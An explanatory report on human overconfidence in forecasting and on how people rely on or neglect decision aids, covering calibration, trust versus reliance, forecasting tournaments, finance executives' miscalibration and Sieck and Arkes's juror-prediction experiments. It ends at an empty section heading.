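# Human overconfidence in forecasting and trust in automated decision aids

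## What do overconfidence, trust and appropriate reliance mean?

A decision aid is a formula, a computer program or an AI system that gives advice to a person who makes the final decision. A doctor may read a scan with a program's diagnosis beside it, and a forecaster may look at a model's probability before settling on her own. Both have to assess how good their own judgement is and how good the advice is in the case at hand. Psychologists have studied the first problem as overconfidence. Engineers and computer scientists have studied the second as trust and reliance, at first with autopilots and industrial controllers and later with AI. An error in either assessment can lead a person to reject good advice or follow bad advice.

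Researchers have tried several remedies. Some show people a system's critical states, the situations in which its choice of action greatly affects the outcome. Others warn people where the system tends to fail, or explain its advice. Whether a remedy works depends on how researchers define success, which they have not always done carefully.

### Overconfidence, calibration and the Brier score

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three errors that had all been called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking one has performed better than one has, as when a student believes she answered eight questions out of ten correctly but answered only five. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people, as when the same student believes she beat most of the class but came near the bottom. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate.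 Researchers often test for it by asking people for a range that should contain the true answer with 90% probability. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) reports that such ranges contain the truth as little as 50% of the time.

The first two errors can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on difficult tasks, people overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. The reverse happens on easy tasks, where people underestimate their performance but wrongly believe they did better than others. A person can therefore be both overconfident and underconfident about the same test, so the claim that "people are overconfident" means little unless we know which error the researchers measured.

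All three forms of overconfidence could lead people to use a decision aid badly, but in different ways. A doctor who is right 65% of the time and thinks it is 80% would see no reason to defer to a program that is right 75% of the time. Overprecision, which means being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants, does harm in individual cases, because someone who is 99% sure of an answer sees little point in looking at advice. It is also the error that matters most in forecasting, because a forecaster states a probability and events then show whether it was too high.

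Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right at that level of confidence. If a forecaster makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence and seven come true, her accuracy is 70% and her overconfidence on those forecasts is 20 percentage points. It takes a longer record to establish that she is overconfident in general, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time if the events are independent.

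The usual measure of overall forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a 90% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.6² = 0.36. If the event happens, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. The 90% forecast therefore scores 0.15 better than the 60% forecast when the event happens and 0.45 worse when it does not.

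In the example of the ten forecasts, seven score 0.01 and three score 0.81, which averages 0.25. The forecaster would have scored the same by saying 50% every time. If she had said 70% every time, she would have scored 0.21, so overconfidence worsened her score by 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap between the probability she stated and the share of forecasts that came true.

Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. A forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance is calibrated if seven of them happen, but she hasn't identified which three won't. Someone who gave 95% to the seven and 5% to the three would have a Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect. A similar difference between being right on average and being right about a particular case recurs in the research on advice.

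### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary for trust in automated aids comes from work on automation in cockpits and factories. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation misuse, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions, and neglect of automation disuse. They used a third term, abuse, for automating a function without regard for the people who must work with it, whether designers or managers do so. They argued that disuse often starts with false alarms, which are common because designers overlook how rare the danger is. For example, a warning system might catch 99% of faults and sound wrongly in only 1% of normal hours. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours, operators will hear about a hundred false alarms for every real one, and may understandably start to ignore the warnings.

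*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of this research, opens with examples of too much trust and too little. Pilots trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and did not intervene before it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course until they ran aground. Some paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

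The review's lasting contribution was to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will serve one's aims under uncertainty. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether and how far a person follows the system's advice. Lee and See linked the two with a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but lacks the time to switch it on, or finds that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence and workload also affect reliance. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, went further and called trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A questionnaire about trust is therefore poor evidence of what people will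 do with advice. General trustfulness may even be a misleading sign that someone will miss a system's failures. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with only 18.7% for the others.

Building on earlier studies of automation, Lee and See argued that trust should match what the system can do, and they borrowed the word "calibration" for this match. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust and leads to misuse, while trust that falls short of it is distrust and leads to disuse. Trust should also have resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that a person trusts one function more than another, or the same function more at one moment than the next.

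The later conditions are harder to meet. Someone who knows that a program is right 70% of the time, and trusts it to that degree in every case, has well-calibrated trust but still can't tell which 30% of its answers to reject.

### The four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
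| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To do this other than by luck, a person needs discrimination, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Discrimination is different from a general tendency to accept advice, and final accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish them.

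The arithmetic is simple when a decision has only two options, because rejecting wrong advice then always produces the right answer. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *a* the share of right advice that the person follows, and *b* the share of wrong advice that she follows. Her accuracy is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

Schoeffer and colleagues work through the case of a system that is right 70% of the time. A person with no discrimination follows right and wrong advice equally often, so *a* = *b*. If she follows 70% of it, she is right in 58% of cases. If she follows all of it, she is right in 70%. Her accuracy has risen by 12 points and she has learned nothing about when the system errs. Yet she could also have reached 70% by following no more advice than before and choosing better which advice to follow. Over 100 decisions the possibilities look like this:

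| | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discrimination, follows 70% | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| No discrimination, follows everything | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Some discrimination, follows 70% | 55 | 15 | 70 |

An experimenter who reported only the last column would score the second and third rows the same. But a person who accepts everything can never do better than the system, and she does worse whenever the system gets worse. The person in the third row catches half of the system's errors, and with a little more skill she would reach synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. Accepting more advice still improves results when the system is much more accurate than the person and she cannot spot its errors. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that when advice is right 90% of the time, anyone who rejects more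 than a fifth of it is bound to do worse than the system alone.

A recent experiment shows the same pattern in real data. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the system's overall verdict decided correctly in 61.8% of cases. Those who also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, reached 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the system. With the added information, participants followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They had mostly become more willing to agree, since the gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong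 advice rose only from 11.6 points to 12.8.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the separation by comparing people's results with those of an ideally rational decision-maker facing the same task. It divides the shortfall into the loss from following the advice too often or too rarely overall and the loss from failing to distinguish cases where people should follow it from cases where they shouldn't.

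### How experiments measure reliance

Most studies of advice taking use the judge-advisor system, a design that *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). A participant gives her own answer, receives advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Researchers compare the two answers to see how the advice affected her judgement.

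*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives a clear example, though the advisers were people. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and another student's, and gave a final estimate. They earned a bonus for every final estimate with a smaller than average error, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

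The standard measure for numerical answers like these is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved her answer towards the advice, divided by the distance between her first answer and the advice.

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, hears advice of 60 and settles on 45, they have moved 5 of the 20 points toward the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they weighted it equally with their own estimate. The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it makes little sense when the final answer lies outside the range between the two, which happened in fewer than 5% of cases in this experiment. A weight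 of 0.27 is also hard to interpret without knowing how good the advice was.

When the answer is a choice between options, researchers instead count how often people switch answers. The informative cases are those in which the person and the machine disagree at first and one of them is correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when the two already agree, since the person may have ignored the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who start out correct keep their answer despite incorrect advice.

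Schoeffer and colleagues object to asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice, because many people in real jobs see the advice from the start, and a participant who has committed to an answer may stick to it. Showing the advice immediately is closer to such work, but then a participant who agrees with the advice may have reached the same answer without it.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed the measures used in 22 studies. In 20 of them, participants made a judgement before seeing the advice. Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 studies. Thirteen reported over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance, and 10 reported relative AI reliance. The reliance counts probably overstate how common these measures are across the field, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

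They also found rival definitions of appropriate reliance. Suppose a person gives a wrong answer, the machine gives the same one, and she keeps it. Ten studies took what the reviewers call the traditional view, which counts this as over-reliance because her final answer agrees with wrong advice. Another ten excluded the case because the advice changed nothing. The remaining two defined appropriate reliance by whether the technology's influence on people was beneficial or harmful. Two experiments can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. The rates are also limited as evidence because 20 of the 22 studies tested laypeople or online crowd workers, and 7 simulated the AI system.

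## How overconfident are people when they forecast?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly regarded analysts of world politics disagreed about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) asks what the word "expert" meant if experts could differ so widely.

Tetlock went on to test political experts' forecasts over many years and published the results in 2005. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which Tetlock co-wrote, reports that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in an expert's own field, but only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside it. People forecasting outside their field were no less accurate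 than the specialists. But Tetlock's experts had no rewards for accuracy, no training in using probabilities and no prompt, unambiguous feedback. A later forecasting tournament provided all three.

### The forecasting tournament

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, sponsored the tournament. Five research groups recruited forecasters and supplied daily probabilities for hundreds of world events. After two years the Good Judgment Project, to which Tetlock and Moore belonged, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four groups. Moore and colleagues analysed three years of the project's data, covering 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions.

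One question asked whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011, and another who would win Taiwan's presidential election in January 2012. IARPA left out events that it considered less than 10% or more than 90% likely, so the questions were fairly hard. They stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked. Forecasters had to give every possible outcome a probability, and these had to add up to 100%. The researchers calculated a Brier score for each day's forecast and ranked participants on leaderboards. Anyone who stayed to the end and made at least 25 forecasts was paid a modest $150 or $250 a year.

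The researchers measured a forecaster's confidence as the probability she gave to the outcome she considered most likely. If she gave three candidates 60%, 30% and 10%, her confidence was 60%, and she was right only if the first candidate won. Average confidence was 65.4% and average accuracy was 63.3%, so the forecasters were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. A review from 2000 found an average gap of 9 points in earlier studies, though few of those studies involved forecasting.

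Confidence also matched accuracy fairly well at most levels of confidence, so the small average gap did not come from large errors cancelling out. The exception was the 7.8% of forecasts in which people said they were certain, which came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true more often, 90% of the time. The worst results came from extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened. If every forecast counts equally, the certain ones account for more than half of the total overconfidence (7.8% of 16 points is about 1.2 points).

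As a question approached its closing date, confidence and accuracy rose together, with confidence always slightly ahead. Forecasters therefore seem to have known roughly how much new information had improved their forecasts. They were much worse at judging their expertise relative to other people, and their ratings of it had little relation to their accuracy or calibration. In the second year, they placed themselves in one of five equal groups from least to most expert. Their average answer was 2.44, but accurate rankings would have averaged 3. They ranked themselves too low while being slightly too sure of their forecasts, and Moore and Healy describe a similar pattern on difficult tasks.

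Moore and colleagues compare their forecasters with meteorologists, whom researchers often treat as models of good calibration. Meteorologists' forecasts of rain the next day had an average Brier score of 0.13, and the tournament's forecasts in the last week of each question averaged 0.14. These close scores are weaker evidence of similar calibration than they seem, because a Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are, and the answer to a three-month question may be fairly obvious by its last week.

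### What training and teams changed

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, and to receive training or not, so we can attribute differences between the four groups to training and teamwork.

| Condition | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
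| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(Rounding explains the small discrepancy in the first and third rows.)

People took the one-hour online training before making their first forecast. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It warned them about excessive caution as well as overconfidence. They also took a test in which they said how sure they were of each answer and then learned how accurate they had been.

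Training cut overconfidence by about half among people working alone, mostly by lowering their confidence. The effect lasted the whole forecasting year. This surprised the researchers, because earlier laboratory programmes had taken many more hours and their benefits had still faded. The researchers suspect that regular feedback helped preserve the effect.

Working in teams made people more accurate, but also slightly more confident. Overconfidence fell from 4.3 points to 2.8 among untrained people, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Still, teams didn't make overconfidence worse, whereas discussion had done so in some earlier studies. The tournament's teams were unusual in that each had about 15 members who interacted only online, and the researchers encouraged them to give reasons and challenge one another. Members didn't have to agree on a forecast, and they had no other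 shared work that might have made them reluctant to argue.

Even untrained people working alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points, which is harder to explain. Everyone in the experiment received scores and feedback, so we can't tell from its design how much these helped. But forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. This suggests that feedback was not the main cause, since calibration should then have improved with practice.

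This may be partly because of who took part. The forecasters were volunteers, 26% had doctorates, and many spent several hours a week on the task. They could also skip questions. Those working alone received the median score of others in the same condition when they skipped a question, so it made sense to answer only when they expected to beat that score. Being able to skip probably helped calibration, but doctors and managers usually can't decline the cases they feel unsure about.

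The paper leaves out the project's best performers, known as superforecasters, in the second and third years, so the results don't depend on them. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen and which would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, though AI systems have since caught up with superforecasters.

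Overconfidence also varies widely from person to person. Among untrained people working alone, its standard deviation was 9.4 points. Some of that variation is luck. If someone has a 61% chance of being right on each of 65 independent questions (the average number people answered), chance alone will move her accuracy by about 6 points in either direction. But the remaining variation is large enough that a group that is well calibrated on average probably includes some people who are far too sure of themselves and others who are not sure enough.

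### Ranges that are too narrow

Finance executives seem much more overconfident. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey used ten years of quarterly surveys of senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of US companies. In each survey, the executives forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure, with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher. The two figures form an 80% range, but it contained the actual return in only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts.

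The executives' ranges were far narrower than the market's history justified. On average they ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of actual one-year returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range that wide.

The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because everyone who answers the same survey is predicting the same return. The data cover only about ten years of market history, including the 2008 crash. None of the 280 executives surveyed in early 2008 gave a range low enough to include the 47.2% fall that followed. But an unlucky decade is not enough to explain the result. After allowing for the overlap between forecasts, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error at 7.8 percentage points, so the shortfall from 80% is more than five standard errors. Even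 in the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, the ranges contained the actual return only 59.1% of the time.

One survey also tested whether the executives were simply bad with numbers. It asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of respondents came within a year of it without a calculator. The size of a respondent's error was not significantly related to how narrow their ranges were.

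Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues later added surveys up to 2017 in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020). The ranges contained the actual return 31.5% of the time over the whole period, and only 24.0% of the time in the added surveys.

The evidence on professional economic forecasters is more mixed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia regularly asks them how likely growth or inflation is to fall within each of several bands, such as 0 to 1% or 1 to 2%. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 forecasts from this survey, going back to 1968. The forecasters were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

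Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, finds less overconfidence in the same survey. It divides the square of each forecaster's error by the variance implied by her probabilities, a ratio that averages one if forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly. For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four, so errors were typically 1.4 to 2 times as large as the probabilities implied. For forecasts less than a year ahead, it was below one, so the forecasters were, if anything, too cautious. The estimates are imprecise at long horizons, and for inflation the data are compatible with good calibration at every horizon.

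The two analyses are hard to reconcile completely. They may differ partly because counting forecasts as right or wrong treats a near miss the same as a large one, while squaring the errors gives large misses more weight. The New York Fed's results also depend on how its economists turn a few probabilities into a full distribution, especially at long horizons.

### Why the results differ

Overconfidence ranges from under 1 point in trained teams to more than 40 points among finance executives. Only training and teamwork were randomly assigned within one study. The other comparisons are between different people answering different questions, so the explanations below are less certain.

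Incentives are one likely cause. The tournament gave people a reason to be honest about their doubts, because a forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by stating the probability she believes. Moore and colleagues suggest that experts who appear in the media or sell books have more to gain from bold claims. The finance executives had no such audience for their survey answers, but no one scored those answers either.

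A lack of feedback does not fully explain overconfidence. Guides to forecasting often advise people to write down explicit predictions and compare them with what happens. The finance executives wrote down their predictions and could easily look up the results. Boutros and colleagues found that when the return fell outside an executive's range, her next range was only about 2 points wider, compared with an average starting width of 12.3 points. At that rate, she would need more than a dozen misses to reach the 40-point width implied by historical returns. In practice, executives widened their ranges less after each successive miss, and by the ninth they did not widen them at all. Those whose early ranges were narrowest adjusted the least.

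Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of rational learning, in which someone who starts out strongly convinced that the market is calm treats a surprising year as a fluke and revises her view only slightly. The executives also had few chances to learn, because each forecast took a year to resolve and gave a single result. Tournament forecasters, by comparison, answered 65 questions on average and received scores that showed how they were doing overall.

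The form of the question probably matters too. A tournament forecaster who knew nothing about a yes-or-no question could say 50% and be reasonably well calibrated, but a finance executive who knew nothing about next year's market still needed to know how much markets usually move. Asking people to assign a probability to every outcome also tends to reduce overconfidence, because it makes them consider alternatives to their favourite. But the Philadelphia Fed's forecasters, who are asked to do this, were still overconfident about growth when looking far enough ahead.

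The time horizon may explain much of the contrast with Tetlock's experts. Most tournament questions resolved within a year, and the forecasters were not specialists. When Tetlock's experts made short-term forecasts outside their own fields, they were overconfident by about 3 points, slightly less than the tournament's untrained individuals. They had no leaderboards, training or regular feedback, so the tournament's methods shouldn't be credited with the whole difference between 12 points and 2. However, longer horizons don't always increase overconfidence. The finance executives' ranges for average returns over ten years were 9.4 points wide, much closer to the historical width of 12.4 than their one-year ranges were.

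### Overconfidence is different from being wrong in one direction

People's forecasts can be too high or too low on average without being overconfident, and the reverse is also possible. The finance executives were overconfident, yet in the longer set of surveys they predicted an average return of 5.0%, which matched the market's actual average. They wrongly expected the return in any single year to be close to that average.

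Forecasts can also be useful when they are biased, meaning too high or too low on average. *Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of social science research. Forecasters overestimated the effects of the treatments under study, but their average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Anyone who knew about the bias could have corrected for it by lowering the forecasts. To detect overconfidence, we would also need to know how sure the forecasters were.

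Recent forecasts of AI progress show why the distinction is important. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

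These misses are large and mostly in the same direction, but they don't prove that anyone was overconfident. A researcher whose best guess was 2054 may have thought almost any date this century was possible. A prediction of 32% with a range from 10% to 95% would have been much too low but not overconfident. We can only test for overconfidence when forecasters state ranges or probabilities.

Todd did give ranges for five of his forecasts. Three results fell inside the ranges, and the other two fell outside because progress was faster than he had expected. This is too little evidence to judge his calibration. If they were 80% ranges, for example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer of five right about 26% of the time even if the questions were independent, and these were not, because faster progress in AI affected all of them. Todd says he didn't know whether the rapid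 progress since 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, and that many of his estimates fell halfway between the two. A midpoint can be a sensible best guess, but the range around it has to be wide enough to cover both possibilities.

Todd also put the chance of AI solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. A forecaster who gives 7% to many events should expect some of them to happen, so one such surprise is weak evidence about the forecaster's calibration.

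A tournament from 2022 offers somewhat stronger evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3%, and subject experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes, and experts 24.6%. This suggests that the superforecasters were too sure that progress would be slow. But all four results reflected the same rapid improvement in language models, so they amount to fewer than four independent surprises.

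The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Predicting faster progress across all technologies would have improved their AI forecasts but made their hydrogen forecasts worse.

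## Does confidence in one's own judgement lead people to ignore good decision aids?

People who overrate their own judgement will see less reason to consult a decision aid than they should. Overconfidence could therefore explain why professionals often leave simple, accurate aids unused. Sieck and Arkes tested this explanation in three experiments, reported in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (2005).

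### Aids that professionals left unused

Discouraging cases from medicine and accounting prompted some of the research on this question. Hospitals were admitting a quarter of a million people without heart disease to coronary care each year. In 1987 Corey and Merenstein tested a formula that estimated a patient's probability of acute heart disease from four facts in the medical history and three from an electrocardiogram. Its probabilities closely matched how often patients really had the disease. Physicians in one emergency room had to use the formula during part of the study. Once it became optional, they used it for only 2.8% of patients.

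Similarly, only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used a bond-rating formula that combined three financial ratios. The Ottawa Ankle Rule, a simple aid for diagnosing fractures, was more widely used. In a survey, 96% of US emergency physicians had heard of it, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because "consistently" is a strict standard and the ankle survey relied on physicians' self-reports. They also don't show why people neglected the aids, though ignorance of the ankle rule can't be the main reason physicians neglected it.

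Sieck and Arkes discuss several reasons besides overconfidence why people ignore decision aids. One is that the benefit of an aid is statistical. If a formula is right 87% of the time and a doctor 74%, the doctor still doesn't know whether she would get the patient in front of her wrong. Aids can also take effort or feel unnatural to use. An auditor may think that rating bonds is her professional duty and that she would be neglecting it if she left it to a formula, and some people find it dehumanizing to judge a person with an equation. If these are the real reasons, correcting people's overconfidence won't change their behavior, because they will find another justification for ignoring the aid.

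Earlier evidence for the role of confidence was only correlational, because the studies did not manipulate confidence. In 1986 Arkes, Dawes and Christensen quizzed people about baseball and then asked them which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They also told participants that always choosing the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who did well on the quiz were more confident of their choices than people who did badly, but they used this rule less and were less accurate. Whitecotton (1996) found that financial analysts who felt more confident about forecasting earnings relied less on a decision aid.

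### An equation that people rarely looked at

Participants in Sieck and Arkes's experiments played a lawyer who had to judge whether prospective jurors thought a terminally ill patient should have the right to end their life. The "jurors" were real respondents to a 1993 US survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, alcohol use, religious attendance and view of premarital sex. They chose "yes" or "no" and gave a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right.

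The researchers fitted an equation to the answers of 286 survey respondents, and it classified 77% of them correctly. It classified 74% correctly in a new group of 184 people, from whom the researchers drew the jurors. The juror's view of premarital sex alone was enough to classify 70% correctly. Participants with access to the equation could click a button to see its answer for any juror and the probability that the answer was right. The researchers told them about the 77% accuracy rate and warned that the equation might do slightly worse on new people.

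In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 in a final test. Half the students had access to the equation. Half received outcome feedback in the first block, meaning they learned each juror's real answer after giving their own.

Access to the equation raised accuracy in the final test from about 62% to 65%. Participants could have done much better by copying the equation's answers, but they looked at it on only 43% of trials without outcome feedback and 30% with feedback. The difference between those two rates was not statistically reliable. Average confidence was about 76% in every group, so participants were overconfident by 11 to 15 points. Outcome feedback did not reliably change their overconfidence.

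Afterwards, the researchers asked participants how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Only one of the two could be right about each juror, so anyone who answered above 50% believed she had beaten the equation in these cases. Participants who had received no outcome feedback estimated 61% on average, and those who had received it estimated 49%. Both groups were actually right only about a quarter of the time, so they overrated themselves by 37 and 24 percentage points respectively. Their estimates must have been partly guesswork, because they had not looked at most of the equation's answers.

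Participants with access to the equation disagreed with it on 20% of jurors. The equation was right in about three-quarters of those cases, and the participants were right in the rest. If they had always followed the equation, their accuracy would have risen by 50 percentage points on those jurors and by 10 points overall, from 65% to about 75%.

### Why ordinary feedback did not help

It is understandable that people can see the right answer 120 times and remain just as overconfident. The five facts predict a juror's opinion only imperfectly, so participants can't tell from a mistake whether they reasoned badly or the juror was unusual. Someone who is right 62% of the time also gets more good news than bad. Feedback does sometimes go together with good calibration. Keren (1987) found that expert bridge players, who soon learn whether they have made their contracts, judged their chances very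 accurately. But they had also played far more bridge than the overconfident players he compared them with.

In their second experiment, Sieck and Arkes paid 148 students and university employees $10 each, in case the first group had not cared enough. Everyone had the equation and received outcome feedback in the first block. The researchers stopped some participants every 40 jurors to ask whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. After the first block, they showed others bar charts of their own average confidence and accuracy, with separate charts for cases where they had agreed and disagreed with the equation.

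Neither method reduced overconfidence, which was between 6 and 8 points in all four groups. The repeated question made people look at the equation on 39% to 48% of trials in the final test, compared with 26% to 29% among those who had not been asked it, but their accuracy hardly changed.

Sieck and Arkes suspect that familiarity was responsible. The question strongly encouraged participants, but didn't require them, to look at the equation during the first block, and they may have got used to it. More recently, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that exposure can increase the use of a tool even when the tool doesn't help. People who had first completed some tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later, easy tasks, compared with 27.7% among those who had first worked alone, although using AI on the easy tasks saved no time or effort on average. Greater use of an aid therefore doesn't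 by itself show that people have become less overconfident or are better off.

### Did reducing overconfidence increase use of the equation?

The third experiment used more demanding feedback. Seventy-five students first judged 60 jurors without the equation or outcome feedback. About half of them then saw charts of their confidence and accuracy, and had to enter both figures from memory. They also had to say whether they should raise or lower their confidence, and by how much. The computer did not let them continue until their answers were right. All 75 then took the final test with the equation available.

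| Final test | No feedback | Enhanced calibration feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which they looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Choices that matched the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |
| Overestimate of own accuracy when disagreeing with the equation | 36 points | 34 points |

The feedback clearly increased use of the equation and improved accuracy. Sieck and Arkes conclude that overconfidence contributes to the neglect of decision aids. But average confidence in the final test was the same in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed only because accuracy rose.

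The researchers had anticipated this possibility. The equation showed a probability with each answer, 75% on average, and people who looked at it more often may have moved their own confidence towards that figure. This explanation is plausible, but the main experiment still did not measure a fall in confidence. The evidence for a fall comes from a separate check in which participants never saw the equation. Their average confidence was 71.1% with the enhanced feedback and 74.6% without it, while accuracy was similar. The one-tailed p-value for a fall in confidence is 0.039. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a rise, would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

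The last row of the table also fits poorly with the hypothesis. If the feedback had made people humbler about overruling the equation, we would expect them to overrate themselves less when they did overrule it, but the two groups hardly differed.

A simpler explanation of the result is that the feedback let participants compare their own record with the equation's. They learned how often they had been right, probably around 60% of the time, and then heard that the equation had been right 77% of the time, which gave them an obvious reason to look at it. The other group never learned their own score. In Moore and Healy's terms, the feedback may have corrected overestimation of overall performance while leaving people just as sure of each individual judgement. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that people neglect aids partly because they don't know how poor their own record is,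 but weaker evidence that they do so because they are too certain in individual cases.

The feedback doesn't seem to have made people better at choosing when to follow the equation. Their choices matched it 9 percentage points more often, and in the first experiment, switching to its answer raised accuracy by about 50 points per case. Following it more often, without choosing the cases any better, would therefore add about 4.5 points to accuracy, close to the actual gain of 4. Following it more often helped in this task because the equation was much more accurate than they were.

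Attitudes to statistics may also matter. In the first experiment, people who felt more positive about statistics looked at the equation much more often (a correlation of 0.54). The relationship was weaker in the second experiment and not statistically reliable in the third, and Sieck and Arkes say they don't know why. They also suggest that raising people's confidence in the aid, for example by asking them to write down why it is useful, may be more practical than trying to reduce overconfidence, which is very hard to do.

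### Evidence that trust matters more than self-confidence

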